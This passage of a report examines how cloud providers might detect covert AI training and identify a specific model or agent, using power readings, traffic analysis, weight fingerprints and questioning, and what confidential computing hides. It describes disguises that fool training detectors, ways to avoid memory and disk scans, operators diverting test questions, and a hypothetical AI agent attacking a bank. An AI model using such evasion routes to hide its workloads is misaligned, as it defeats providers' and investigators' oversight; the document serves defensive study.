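NVML readings reach the provider through software that the customer may control. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the software by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI tasks, taking about ten million samples a second. Their classifier put 97 per cent of recordings in the right class when tested on models it had not been trained on. Labelling every recording as a training workload would have scored 55 per cent. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent at 38,000 samples a second.

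Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. For three of the four disguises, it detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings. For the hardest, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a test that searched for the dip from the optimizer update raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. But they designed this test specifically for the disguise that the classifier had missed, so the result is little evidence of how well they would detect a new one.

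The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a ten-day job would take between 14 and 33 days. The extra time could be ruinously expensive for a developer that rents thousands of chips. It matters much less for a small job, and hardly at all to someone using a stolen account, who won't pay the bill.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) directly tests how well such results carry over. Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of GPU. The classifier trained only on ordinary jobs completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The one also trained on disguised jobs caught that run, but it labelled every window of prompt reading as training. Prompt reading was the only kind of inference in the original recordings, so it should have been the easiest kind to recognise. Kimpson's model was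 much smaller than the originals and the recording equipment differed, which may account for some of the failure, but a provider with thousands of customers would encounter much larger differences.

In Kimpson's own method, the customer declares what it will run, the inspector records that work, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from the recording. On one GPU with one small model, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows, including those disguised in any of five ways. The median delay was three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But all except about half an hour of that was idle time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip remains uncertain.

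The method suits customers who run a steady workload and are obliged to declare it. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so an ordinary cloud customer who starts a physics simulation would set it off. Kimpson also found that if the recordings of declared work were incomplete or contaminated, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Running a known training job now and then would expose some of these failures, but not all.

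*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using a single meter for a whole facility, because putting a probe on every GPU would be a large undertaking. The method tracks the once-a-second rise and fall in power use during training, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale experiments, training a model to the same standard with that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computation.

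All the power data came from a simulation in which one job used 90 per cent of the computing power. This reasonably represents a building devoted to one AI developer. In a building that hundreds of cloud customers share, there may be no single job that dominates the total, and any other load with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm. A correct detection would still show only that someone in the building was training a model.

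*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, addresses how much hidden computation of any kind could be consistent with a given power trace. That could give a provider an upper limit on how much computation a customer ran, without relying on the customer's own utilisation figures.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

How much a 3 per cent error rate matters depends on how rare the target is. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier performs as well as it did in their tests.

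| | Training jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged as training | 99 | 303 |

The provider gets 402 alerts, of which 99 are right, or about one in four. In general, if a share *p* of jobs are training, the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

share of alerts that are right = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the researchers' tests, 97.4 per cent of alerts were correct, because roughly half of the windows came from training. For 90 per cent of alerts to be correct at this hypothetical provider, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06 per cent to about 0.11 per cent, or 11 false alerts among 9,900 jobs.

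The example also assumes that the classifier gives one verdict per job, whereas Rahman and Tajdari scored 30-second windows. An hour contains 120 of those. If a provider acted on any single flagged window, and if mistakes occurred independently, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one-hour job would be

1 − (1 − 0.0306)¹²⁰ ≈ 98 per cent

A sensible provider would wait for several flagged windows before acting. Kimpson's monitor required three of five consecutive windows to be flagged. Waiting removes random mistakes, but it doesn't help with a harmless job that resembles training throughout. The published error rate doesn't separate these two kinds of mistake, so it is hard to know how much waiting would help.

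Filtering by hardware first is probably more effective. Suppose the provider examines only jobs above a certain size, and 80 of the 400 that remain are training. The same classifier would correctly flag 79 and wrongly flag about ten, so nearly nine in ten alerts would be right. The provider would miss 20 small training jobs, which may be acceptable if it is enforcing a rule about very large models. But the filter could also exclude the target if it is a single machine with eight GPUs.

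Even a perfect classifier would leave far too many candidates in a search for the system that attacked the bank. If 4,000 of the 10,000 jobs serve AI models, it would identify 4,000 machines, nearly all of them running chatbots, coding assistants and other ordinary services.

Classification is much more useful when the provider already has a suspect. Suppose other evidence, such as an address lookup, has produced a short list of machines, and half of them are doing the kind of work investigators are looking for. With the same error rates, about 97 per cent of alerts would be right. In the studio's case, a power record that shows steady video rendering at the time of the attack would be a good reason to check the bank's clock before disconnecting anyone.

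### Real fleets and forged readings

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server. They expect heavy communication to make training across many servers recognisable too, but they haven't tested this. Their collection also lacks some of the most common work in a commercial cloud, including model serving for many simultaneous users and large data-processing jobs. An unfamiliar kind of harmless work could produce many more false alerts than the 3.06 per cent rate suggests. They tested only Nvidia chips, while Google and Amazon also rent out chips of their own design.

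Real workloads will also change. Heim and colleagues warned that new algorithms and hardware would alter the patterns that classifiers rely on, so providers would have to keep updating the classifiers. Ansari adds that the distinction between training and inference may become less clear. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many attempted answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well. A long stretch of such a job can look just like a model serving customers, and Rahman and Tajdari list no ordinary training jobs of this kind.

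The provider also needs readings it can trust. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say their results hold only if the readings are genuine. They assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the host's operating system. This is plausible for a managed cluster, where the provider usually runs the operating system. With bare metal, the customer runs it, so an NVML reading is only as trustworthy as the customer. Rahman and Tajdari call for chips that sign their readings and protect them from tampering, but Monfared and colleagues say that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy mechanism for monitoring use.

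Until such chips exist, a provider can compare the counters with its own power meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a desktop computer with an ordinary smart plug. For undisguised jobs, the power at the wall rose almost watt for watt with the GPU's reported power. Several of the disguises kept the rest of the computer busy. The GPU's counters didn't register the extra power this used, but the plug showed the computer drawing 180 to 230 watts on top of the GPU's own consumption, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs.

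Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify what chips are doing from their power draw if a government were determined to hide its activity in its own data centres. A cloud provider has an easier task because it owns the building and the servers. A customer would have trouble interfering with the provider's meters, but could still alter the job to change its power draw.

Monfared and colleagues try to check whether a GPU is busy without trusting it or its host. They send the GPU a calculation of known difficulty and time the answer, which arrives late if the GPU is doing other work. Some of these puzzles also fill the GPU's memory, which makes it harder to keep a large model there unnoticed. The puzzles use power and compete with the customer's own work, so paying customers might object. The puzzles can reveal that a supposedly idle GPU is busy, but not whether it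 is training a model, answering questions or rendering the studio's video.

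## Recognising one particular AI system

Suppose the power record shows that the design studio's eight GPUs were running a language model when somebody attacked the bank. Thousands of other machines at the same provider were also running language models. To tell whether the studio's machine was running the wanted system, the provider needs a signature, meaning a measurable trait that this system has and the others lack. The choice of trait depends on what people mean by "the same AI system".

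### When two copies count as the same

A developer whose model has been stolen would want to find its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and any fine-tuned copies, which somebody has trained further for a new purpose. Fine-tuned copies usually remain recognisable. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that their answers tend to stay closer to the original model's than to those of unrelated models.

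A regulator who has tested a model for safety would define "the same model" more narrowly than a developer protecting its property. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) treats each combination of weights and settings as a separate system, because the same weights can behave quite differently with another system prompt (the standing instructions a customer gives a model), a different degree of randomness, or quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The paper also tested "abliterated" models, whose weights somebody has edited to disable refusals. LLMmap, an established identification method, generally labelled these as the original model. That label suits the developer, but it could lead the regulator to mistake an unsafe model for one that had passed its tests.

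The bank wants to stop an attack in progress, but the model may be the most replaceable part of the system carrying it out. If the agent program keeps its instructions, notes and stolen passwords in ordinary files, its operator could replace GLM-5.2 with Kimi K3 halfway through and the attack would continue. In an emergency, it therefore seems most useful to define the AI system by its ongoing task, but most research on signatures is about recognising models.

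| Signature | What the provider needs | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight files | The files | Any alteration, including saving them in another format |
| Hash of the container image | The image, or the order for it | Rebuilding the image |
| Memory size | GPU memory readings | Quantisation, space reserved for conversations |
| Fingerprint of the weights | The weights, on disk or in memory | Removing parts of the model, for some methods |
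| Answers to test questions | A way to question the model | System prompt, randomness, fine-tuning |
| Size and timing of encrypted packets | A recording of individual packets | Wording of prompts, padding, serving software |
| Power or radio emissions | Readings from the chip or a sensor near it | A different chip or software library |

### Files and memory

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If the provider can read the studio's weight files, it can compare their hashes with those of the published GLM-5.2 files. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly the same. A mismatch is only weak evidence of a different model, because the studio might have split the same weights into files of a different size.

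Container images are easier to check, since a managed container service handles them anyway. But a standard vLLM image contains the serving software without a model, so customers who serve different models can have images with the same hash. The image of an unusual agent program would be much more distinctive, at least until its operator rebuilt the image.

The size of a machine's GPU memory mainly helps to rule models out. GLM-5.2, for example, can't fit on a machine with 200 gigabytes. The amount of memory in use is of limited help, because the serving software vLLM normally claims most of a GPU's memory at the start to leave room for conversations. The provider could learn more from the layout of the memory, meaning the size and order of the blocks of weights, but it would have to inspect the customer's memory.

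### Fingerprints of the weights

A weight fingerprint is a summary of a model's weights that should change little when somebody modifies the model. Spectral fingerprints, for instance, describe how strongly the weight matrices stretch their inputs in different directions, which changes little when every weight is rounded slightly. A thief can also rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes recent methods designed to give the same fingerprint after such a rearrangement.

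*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compared 29 pairs of models on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary variants of the same model scored at least 0.97, and unrelated models at most 0.23. Copies altered by quantisation, pruning (removing some parts) or distillation (training on another model's answers) scored at least 0.91, including one that had lost six of its 32 layers. The gap is wide, but 29 pairs is a small test. Other methods are more fragile. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one fingerprint lost nearly all similarity after pruning, and another stayed below 0.58.

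*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, tested eight methods on 149 versions of widely used open models. It set each method's threshold so that 1 per cent of unrelated models would match by mistake. The two methods that analysed the weights directly recognised 94 and 99 per cent of a model's descendants. The four that could only query the model recognised between 23 and 36 per cent. The most reliable methods therefore need access to the weights, which are the data a provider is least able to read.

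### Questioning the model

In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) developed a better way to identify a model from its answers. Their program asks the unknown model a question on a subject that the service normally handles, then compares the model with a list of candidates in three ways. It asks the candidates the same question. It gives them the first half of the unknown model's answer and compares their continuations with the real second half. It also asks the unknown model and the candidates a follow-up question. The program guesses the candidate whose answers are closest overall in wording and meaning.

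The test covered 12 models, each under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models to choose from. The first guess was right 80.6 per cent of the time, against 7.5 to 48.1 per cent for three older methods. This is much better than expected from the survey's figures, but the task was easier because the right model was always among the candidates and the program didn't have to recognise fine-tuned descendants.

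Richardeau and colleagues asked models for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun", to tell apart different set-ups of the same model. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and each set-up deviates from randomness in its own way. With 32 requests, the method identified the correct set-up from among 237 in 77 per cent of cases. It almost always identified the underlying model correctly, so most of its mistakes were between set-ups of the same model.

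A provider can do none of this unless the model answers its questions. The studio may have put GLM-5.2 behind a password, or allowed only its own agent program to reach it. Richardeau and colleagues assume that the operator is honest, but acknowledge that a dishonest one could recognise test questions and pass them to another model.

### Encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the text a model sends, but not the size or timing of the packets. Many services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The size of each piece depends on how the model divides words, and the gaps between pieces depend on how fast it runs.

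For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. Their classifier identified the correct model 97.7 per cent of the time. In a test with different numbers of models, accuracy fell from 98.5 per cent with five to 92.2 per cent with 20. The classifier could also distinguish between two models built on the same base. But adding extra instructions around each prompt, which a customer could do for free, cut accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent.

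The provider carries this traffic and is well placed to record it, but its usual records probably wouldn't be enough. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, bursts (runs of packets that travel in one direction without a reply) gave 94 per cent accuracy on their own, while totals for volume and direction gave only 30 per cent. Flow logs contain totals, so the provider would have to record individual packets, which is a much larger job. The tests also ran every model on the same server. A copy of the same model on other chips, or with other serving software, would send its packets at a different pace.

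### Power and radio emissions

A chip's power draw and radio emissions vary as it works through the layers of a model, so they can reveal the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). Maia, Xiao and colleagues showed this in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* with a magnetic sensor placed against a GPU's power cable. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a radio antenna up to six metres away in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. They identified 97.6 per cent of layers correctly and estimated the layers' settings with 94 per cent accuracy. *Energon* (2025) identified a model's family from a GPU's power and temperature readings, with an average accuracy above 89 per cent.

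A provider can put a sensor inside the server, so distance is not an obstacle. Interference may be one, because a rack holds many GPUs, and in tests by Xiao and colleagues a single Wi-Fi router a metre away lowered layer accuracy by about nine percentage points. They tested consumer GPUs one at a time and left models that run across several GPUs, as GLM-5.2 does, to future work. When they tested on a different generation of GPU from the one they had trained on, layer accuracy averaged 70.5 per cent.

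Even a perfect reading of the architecture would not identify the weights, because GLM-5.2 and a version fine-tuned for crime normally have the same layers. *Kraken* (2026) explores whether radio emissions could also reveal the small set of extra weights that a common form of fine-tuning adds. For now, reading the architecture is most useful for ruling out a suspect whose model has the wrong number of layers.

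### Four hard cases

If the bank's attacker used GLM-5.2 exactly as Z.ai published it, and 2,000 of the provider's customers run the same files, the hash will match all 2,000. Questioning the models might reveal which of them has the attacker's system prompt, but Richardeau and colleagues' method is weakest at this task. It recognised set-ups with two of their four prompts, which gave the model conservative and liberal personas, only 55 to 57 per cent of the time. The provider would do better to start from the address in the bank's log and use the hash to confirm what that one machine was running.

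A quantised copy of stolen weights poses nearly the opposite problem, because only one customer should have it but the simple signatures fail. Suppose the thief takes a secret model as large as GLM-5.2 and cuts each weight from eight bits to four. Every file hash changes, and the model shrinks from about 743 gigabytes to 372, so it fits on four H200s instead of eight. A weight fingerprint should still match, and the developer could calculate the fingerprint without giving the provider the model.

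If the provider checked 4,000 machines that serve AI models, it would wrongly flag about 40 at the survey's false-match rate of 1 per cent. It would almost certainly flag the thief's machine too if it could read the models' weights, but if it could only ask the models questions, the chance would be about one in three at best. Providers normally can't read their customers' weights, so the weight-based method is more likely to be used to confirm a suspicion, with the customer's consent or a court order, than to search a whole cloud.

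The developer can make a model easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint in it before any theft. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) edits a model so that its answers to certain questions spell out a hidden code. In three models, 97 to 100 per cent of the code's bits survived four-bit quantisation, and error correction can repair a few wrong bits. This makes questioning far more reliable, but only for models that were fingerprinted in advance.

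In another case, the rented machine holds no model weights. The attacker runs an agent program on a cheap virtual machine, and the program sends its requests to a model hosted by another company. The machine's provider then cannot identify the system from weight files, GPU memory or radio emissions. The provider may still recognise the agent's container image, or see steady traffic to and from the address of a well-known model company. That address is weak evidence because so many ordinary programs use such models, and the attacker could hide it by using a relay.

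The traffic may also reveal what the agents are doing. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic of teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software and analysing contracts, and identified the kind of task up to 90.7 per cent of the time. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5 to 78 per cent. But accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent when the agents divided the work in a way the classifier hadn't been trained on. None of the tasks was an attack on a network, and every agent used the same small model on the researchers' own server, which sent each piece of text separately. According to *NetEcho* (2025), OpenAI and other companies put several pieces into each packet on the connections that programs use. The method may therefore be less accurate on agents outside the experiment.

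The company that hosts the model is much better placed to recognise the system, since the prompts it receives may include the agent's notes, but it can't see the connections to the bank. To identify the whole system, somebody would have to match the requests this company receives to the machine hosted by the other company, for example by comparing timestamps.

The last case is a system that investigators know only by its behaviour. The bank has a log of the attack and perhaps some emails that the agent wrote to its staff, but no copy of the model or the program. The emails may hold a clue, because a language model tends to find its own writing more predictable than other models do. For a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), the usual measure is

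average surprise = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability that a candidate model gives to each token. Li and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of four small open models, and each model generally had the lowest average on its own answers. An investigator could run the emails through every open model in the same way. Four candidates make a very small test, though, and only the developers of closed models could calculate the figure for theirs. If the answer came back as GLM-5.2, the provider would again have 2,000 customers to choose from. It would probably learn more by looking for other machines that had contacted the bank or the same relays.

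### The need for a reference sample

In each case, a provider depends on others for the information it needs to search. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and calculate its hashes. For a secret model, only the developer can supply a fingerprint, and it may hesitate to tell a competitor's cloud business that it has lost control of its weights. For a new agent program, there may be no sample until an investigator seizes a machine that runs it.

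High accuracy figures can hide this dependence. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier always chooses one of the models it has learned, so it names the wrong one if the true model is missing. Richardeau and colleagues tried to detect systems missing from their reference set, which made up about a tenth of the test. They caught 41 per cent of these systems, and only 23 per cent of their alerts were correct. Li and colleagues' program gives no answer when its two best candidates score too closely, which is sensible but leaves the investigator without a name.

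A method can also perform better on the models used to develop it than on new ones. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise model families from the number of tokens a service reports for each prompt. The method was perfect during development, but on models set aside for the final test it could make a comparison in only half of the cases. Where it could, it recognised half of the related pairs.

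Developers could prepare for a search by keeping hashes, weight fingerprints and planted codes for every model they store, along with copies of their agent programs. Traffic and power samples are harder to prepare because they depend on the chips and software the thief uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could give verifiable reports of their work, including which deployments have taken place. With such a report, the provider could avoid having to guess the model from its packets or power draw, but would still need the developer's record for comparison.

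## What encryption and confidential computing hide from the provider

The most reliable methods of recognising a model require access to its weights. Whether the provider can read the weights on the design studio's machine depends on how the studio has encrypted them, who holds the keys and what the provider has promised its customers.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It can protect data in storage, in transit across a network, or in use (in memory while a program works on it). Storage encryption is now routine. Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal study of plans to make providers report on AI training. AWS has automatically encrypted new files in its main storage service since January 2023.

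Disk encryption doesn't protect data while a program is using it. If the studio encrypts its GLM-5.2 files, its machine must decrypt them to load the model, which leaves the weights readable in memory. Encryption in transit protects data only between the two ends of a connection. If the studio runs GLM-5.2 on its own rented machine, the provider can't read the prompts as they cross its network. But if the studio sends them to a model that the provider hosts, the provider's servers are one end of the connection and must decrypt the prompts to answer them.

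### Who holds the keys

| Arrangement | Who holds the key | What the provider is technically able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Default storage encryption | The provider | The whole disk |
| Customer-managed key | The provider's key service, which follows the customer's instructions | The disk, as long as the customer leaves the key switched on |
| Customer-supplied key | The customer, who sends it when a machine needs the disk | The disk, while the machine is using it |
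| Encryption before upload | The customer | Nothing in storage, but possibly the memory of a rented machine that decrypts the data |
| Confidential computing | The processor and GPU, which create keys for the data in use | Neither the memory nor any disk whose key exists only inside the protected machine |

Default encryption protects customers against someone who steals a disk, but not against the provider. With a customer-managed key, the studio can disable the key so that even the provider's own systems can't open the disk. An attacker who controls the studio's account could do the same to lock investigators out.

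### What the provider has promised not to read

Where the provider holds the key, contracts and internal rules keep its staff out of customers' files. According to Lu, Amazon promises not to access customer content without consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no back doors into its products. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services. A court order can override such promises, but it doesn't enable the provider to decrypt data when only the customer has the key.

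AWS counts its hypervisor, which has no login, as confidential computing, though it is a borderline case. The barrier is technical, but AWS built it and could presumably build future machines differently. Under a stricter definition, the chip manufacturer's hardware enforces the barrier, and the customer can check that it is working.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A dispute over the Israeli military's use of Azure shows how much a provider can learn without reading a customer's data. Microsoft (2025) said in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or broken its terms of service. Microsoft also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud supplied by other companies.

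On 6 August, The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from the mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

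Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that nobody in the second review opened the ministry's files. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's article. Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. He gave Microsoft's privacy commitments as the reason and didn't mention encryption.

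The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that Microsoft's investigation never examined the contents of the data. Storage bills can't show whose calls were stored. They were still enough for Microsoft to act, because a company can enforce its own terms without proving its case in court. But the first review had found no violation, and Microsoft opened the second because The Guardian had made more precise allegations. Business records seem better suited to checking a specific accusation than to discovering misuse.

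Microsoft probably spent the 50 days investigating and deciding, since disabling a subscription is quick. In a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, sources said the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article and was planning to transfer it to AWS, so the delay may have mattered.

Evidence from a US criminal case complicates that account. The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* describes a document that a representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, gave the FBI. According to the document, Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the original recordings of a suspect's calls since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. These may not be the recordings the unit moved, or the move may have been incomplete. The defendant has used the loss of access to challenge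 the copies prosecutors want to rely on.

### How a confidential machine starts

Microsoft could in principle have broken its promise and looked. Confidential computing is meant to remove that option. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how it works on Nvidia's two recent generations of data-centre GPU. The server also needs a processor with matching protection, either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. If the studio wanted to run GLM-5.2 this way, the process would go roughly as follows:

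1. **Memory encryption.** The studio orders a confidential virtual machine. The processor creates a key for it and encrypts whatever the machine writes to memory. The hypervisor still decides how much memory and processor time the machine gets, but if it reads that memory, it finds only scrambled data.
2. **Measured start-up.** Before the machine runs its first software, the processor records a hash of it. The GPU checks that its own firmware carries Nvidia's signature, and its hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.
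3. **A protected link.** The Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a secret key. From then on they encrypt the data they send each other.
4. **Attestation.** The processor and the GPU each produce a signed statement about their identity, firmware and settings. The processor's statement includes the hash from the start-up. The studio checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The GPU accepts programs only after this check succeeds.
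5. **Key release.** The studio keeps the key to its encrypted model files somewhere else, such as on its own premises. Once the statements pass, it sends the key to the protected machine, which decrypts the weights and loads them.
6. **Shutdown.** When the machine closes or the GPU resets, the hardware destroys the memory keys.

The third step has to work even though the provider's own equipment carries the messages. The driver and the GPU use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, they share two public numbers, *g* and a large prime *p*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p* (the remainder after dividing by *p*), while the GPU picks *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Each raises what it receives to its own secret power, and both get the same result:

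(*gᵇ*)ᵃ mod *p* = (*gᵃ*)ᵇ mod *p*

A provider that records both messages can't feasibly calculate this result. It could try to impersonate the GPU, but a genuine GPU can prove its identity with a key that Nvidia fuses into the chip.

The processor doesn't normally let a GPU read a confidential machine's memory directly, so the driver places encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. Each message carries a tag that exposes any alteration, and both sides count messages so that nobody can replay an old one. Because the provider can read the shared area, it may be able to see how much encrypted data passes through and when. Newer hardware can encrypt the connection and do without the shared area.

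GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which are GPUs from the older Hopper generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a confidential machine can use all eight, but that the data the GPUs exchange stays unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts that data too. Nvidia designed the protection to withstand basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic on the server's connectors, but not sophisticated ones. Researchers have broken some of the protections in confidential computing by physically tampering with the hardware.

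### Availability and use

AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer some form of confidential computing, and Google promotes it for AI. It is unclear how many customers use it in 2026. Slower performance and inconvenience are probably not the main obstacles. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes the switch as seamless for users. Nvidia measured only a small loss of speed when it served the open model Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell chips. The company has an interest in that result, but it is plausible for inference, because the chips work mostly on data already in their own memory.

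According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, customers still can't attach TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to a confidential machine or convert an existing machine to a confidential one. A customer who wants the protection must therefore request it when creating the machine, and the control plane will have a record of the request.

Nvidia (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA among the other features that don't work in confidential mode. It lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly, and large training clusters use it to exchange data quickly between servers. Its absence probably makes confidential mode unattractive for training across thousands of chips, but it matters much less to someone who runs GLM-5.2 on one server.

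### What the provider can still observe

A confidential machine still uses electricity and network connections, and somebody still has to pay for it.

| Information | Ordinary virtual machine with GPUs | Confidential virtual machine with GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Account, machine type, start and end times | Yes | Yes, along with the request for confidential mode |
| Addresses contacted, volume and timing of traffic | Yes | Yes |
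| Power at the server's supply or cables | Yes, if the provider has a meter there | The same |
| GPU readings through Nvidia's driver | Only if the driver runs on the host or the customer shares them | Only if the customer shares them |
| GPU readings through the server's management controller | Inventory, temperature and performance counters | Basic health of the card |
| Detailed GPU performance counters | Through Nvidia's developer tools | Switched off, except in a mode for software developers |
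| Contents of memory | Depends on the provider's design | No |

The restrictions on GPU readings weaken the easiest way of classifying workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used nine readings from NVML, which obtains them through Nvidia's driver. On a confidential machine, the driver runs inside the customer's protected system. Nvidia tells providers not to install one on the host, because the host would take control of the GPU and the customer couldn't use it. The same is true of any virtual machine that has a whole GPU to itself, so confidential computing isn't the only reason a provider may lack these readings.

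A server's management controller is a small separate computer that technicians use to monitor and repair the machine remotely. Normally it can report a GPU's temperature and performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in confidential computing mode the GPU limits this access to anonymous information about the card's health, but they don't list which readings that includes. It probably includes temperature and power, because a provider needs them to prevent damage. It is unlikely to include detailed measurements of the chip's activity, since Nvidia disables performance counters to stop others from inferring what the chip is doing.

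The provider can still put its own meter on the power cables, and classifiers that use electrical current or network traffic don't need data reported by the GPU. Confidential mode may even make power readings easier to interpret. It doesn't support Nvidia's method of dividing a GPU among several users, so all the power a chip draws is for one customer's work.

The provider also keeps control of the machine. It can disconnect the network or cut the power, and Nvidia doesn't offer protection against such interruptions. Either action would stop the attack on the bank. But cutting the power destroys the memory encryption keys, and preserving evidence from encrypted memory is much harder than from unencrypted memory.

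### Security scans that stop working

Providers can build tools that inspect customers' memory. Google Cloud offers one called VM Threat Detection, which reads the memory of a running virtual machine from the hypervisor. It scans each machine immediately after the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. It looks for cryptocurrency mining programs, partly by comparing hashes of memory pages with those of known mining software, and for rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. It also copies the machine's disk at least once a day and searches the copy for known malware.

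A similar tool could presumably search for an agent program if investigators had a copy to compare. Because the scan runs outside the customer's machine, software inside has trouble interfering with it. But the memory scan doesn't work on Google's Confidential VMs, because the processor encrypts their memory, and the disk scan doesn't support disks encrypted with customer-managed or customer-supplied keys. An operator can therefore avoid both scans by choosing two ordinary security options when setting up a machine.

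These scans protect customers who subscribe to Google's security service, who receive the results and can switch the scans off. Losing the scans is most serious for a business whose account has been stolen, because the thief could create confidential machines that the business's memory scanner can't inspect. The business would still have the bill and a record that the machines were created.

### Proving what a machine runs

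The hardware that hides a workload can also help an honest customer prove what it is running. Suppose the studio's machine loads a small, published program that hashes each model's weights before starting it and runs nothing else. The attestation includes that program's own hash. An outsider who trusts the chip manufacturers and has examined the program could confirm that the machine runs only GLM-5.2, without seeing any prompts. This would be much stronger evidence than a guess based on power draw.

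The studio would have to set this up in advance, because an attestation made on Friday can't establish what an unprepared machine did on Monday. The attestation must also cover everything relevant, since measuring the operating system alone doesn't identify a program started later. Even a complete measurement of GLM-5.2 and its serving software would be identical for a teacher and for the bank's attacker, because only their prompts differ. To rule out the attack, the studio would need to prove how its machine behaves, for example that the measured software blocks all connections except those to the studio's own clients.

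The signed statements normally go to the customer, so a provider learns nothing from them unless the customer passes them on, which an attacker has no reason to do. A provider or government could require attestation from everyone who rents more than a certain number of chips, but many customers would refuse because they have legitimate secrets or old software.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips which report on their own work could also let auditors test a model without direct access to its weights. They caution that the chips would have to resist physical tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including governments, and that badly designed reporting could be used for surveillance.

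### Whether a government can force decryption

A government could instead demand access to the data. Lu argues that this would revive the long dispute over encryption back doors, which give the authorities hidden access, and that in the United States it could violate two constitutional protections.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. A company is generally free to search its own service for its own reasons, and courts have accepted this argument from Facebook and Microsoft when they scanned for child abuse images. But if a law required a provider to inspect customers' training data, the provider might become an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would limit its searches. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data or pay for confidential computing have a reasonable expectation of privacy, much like someone who locks a briefcase.

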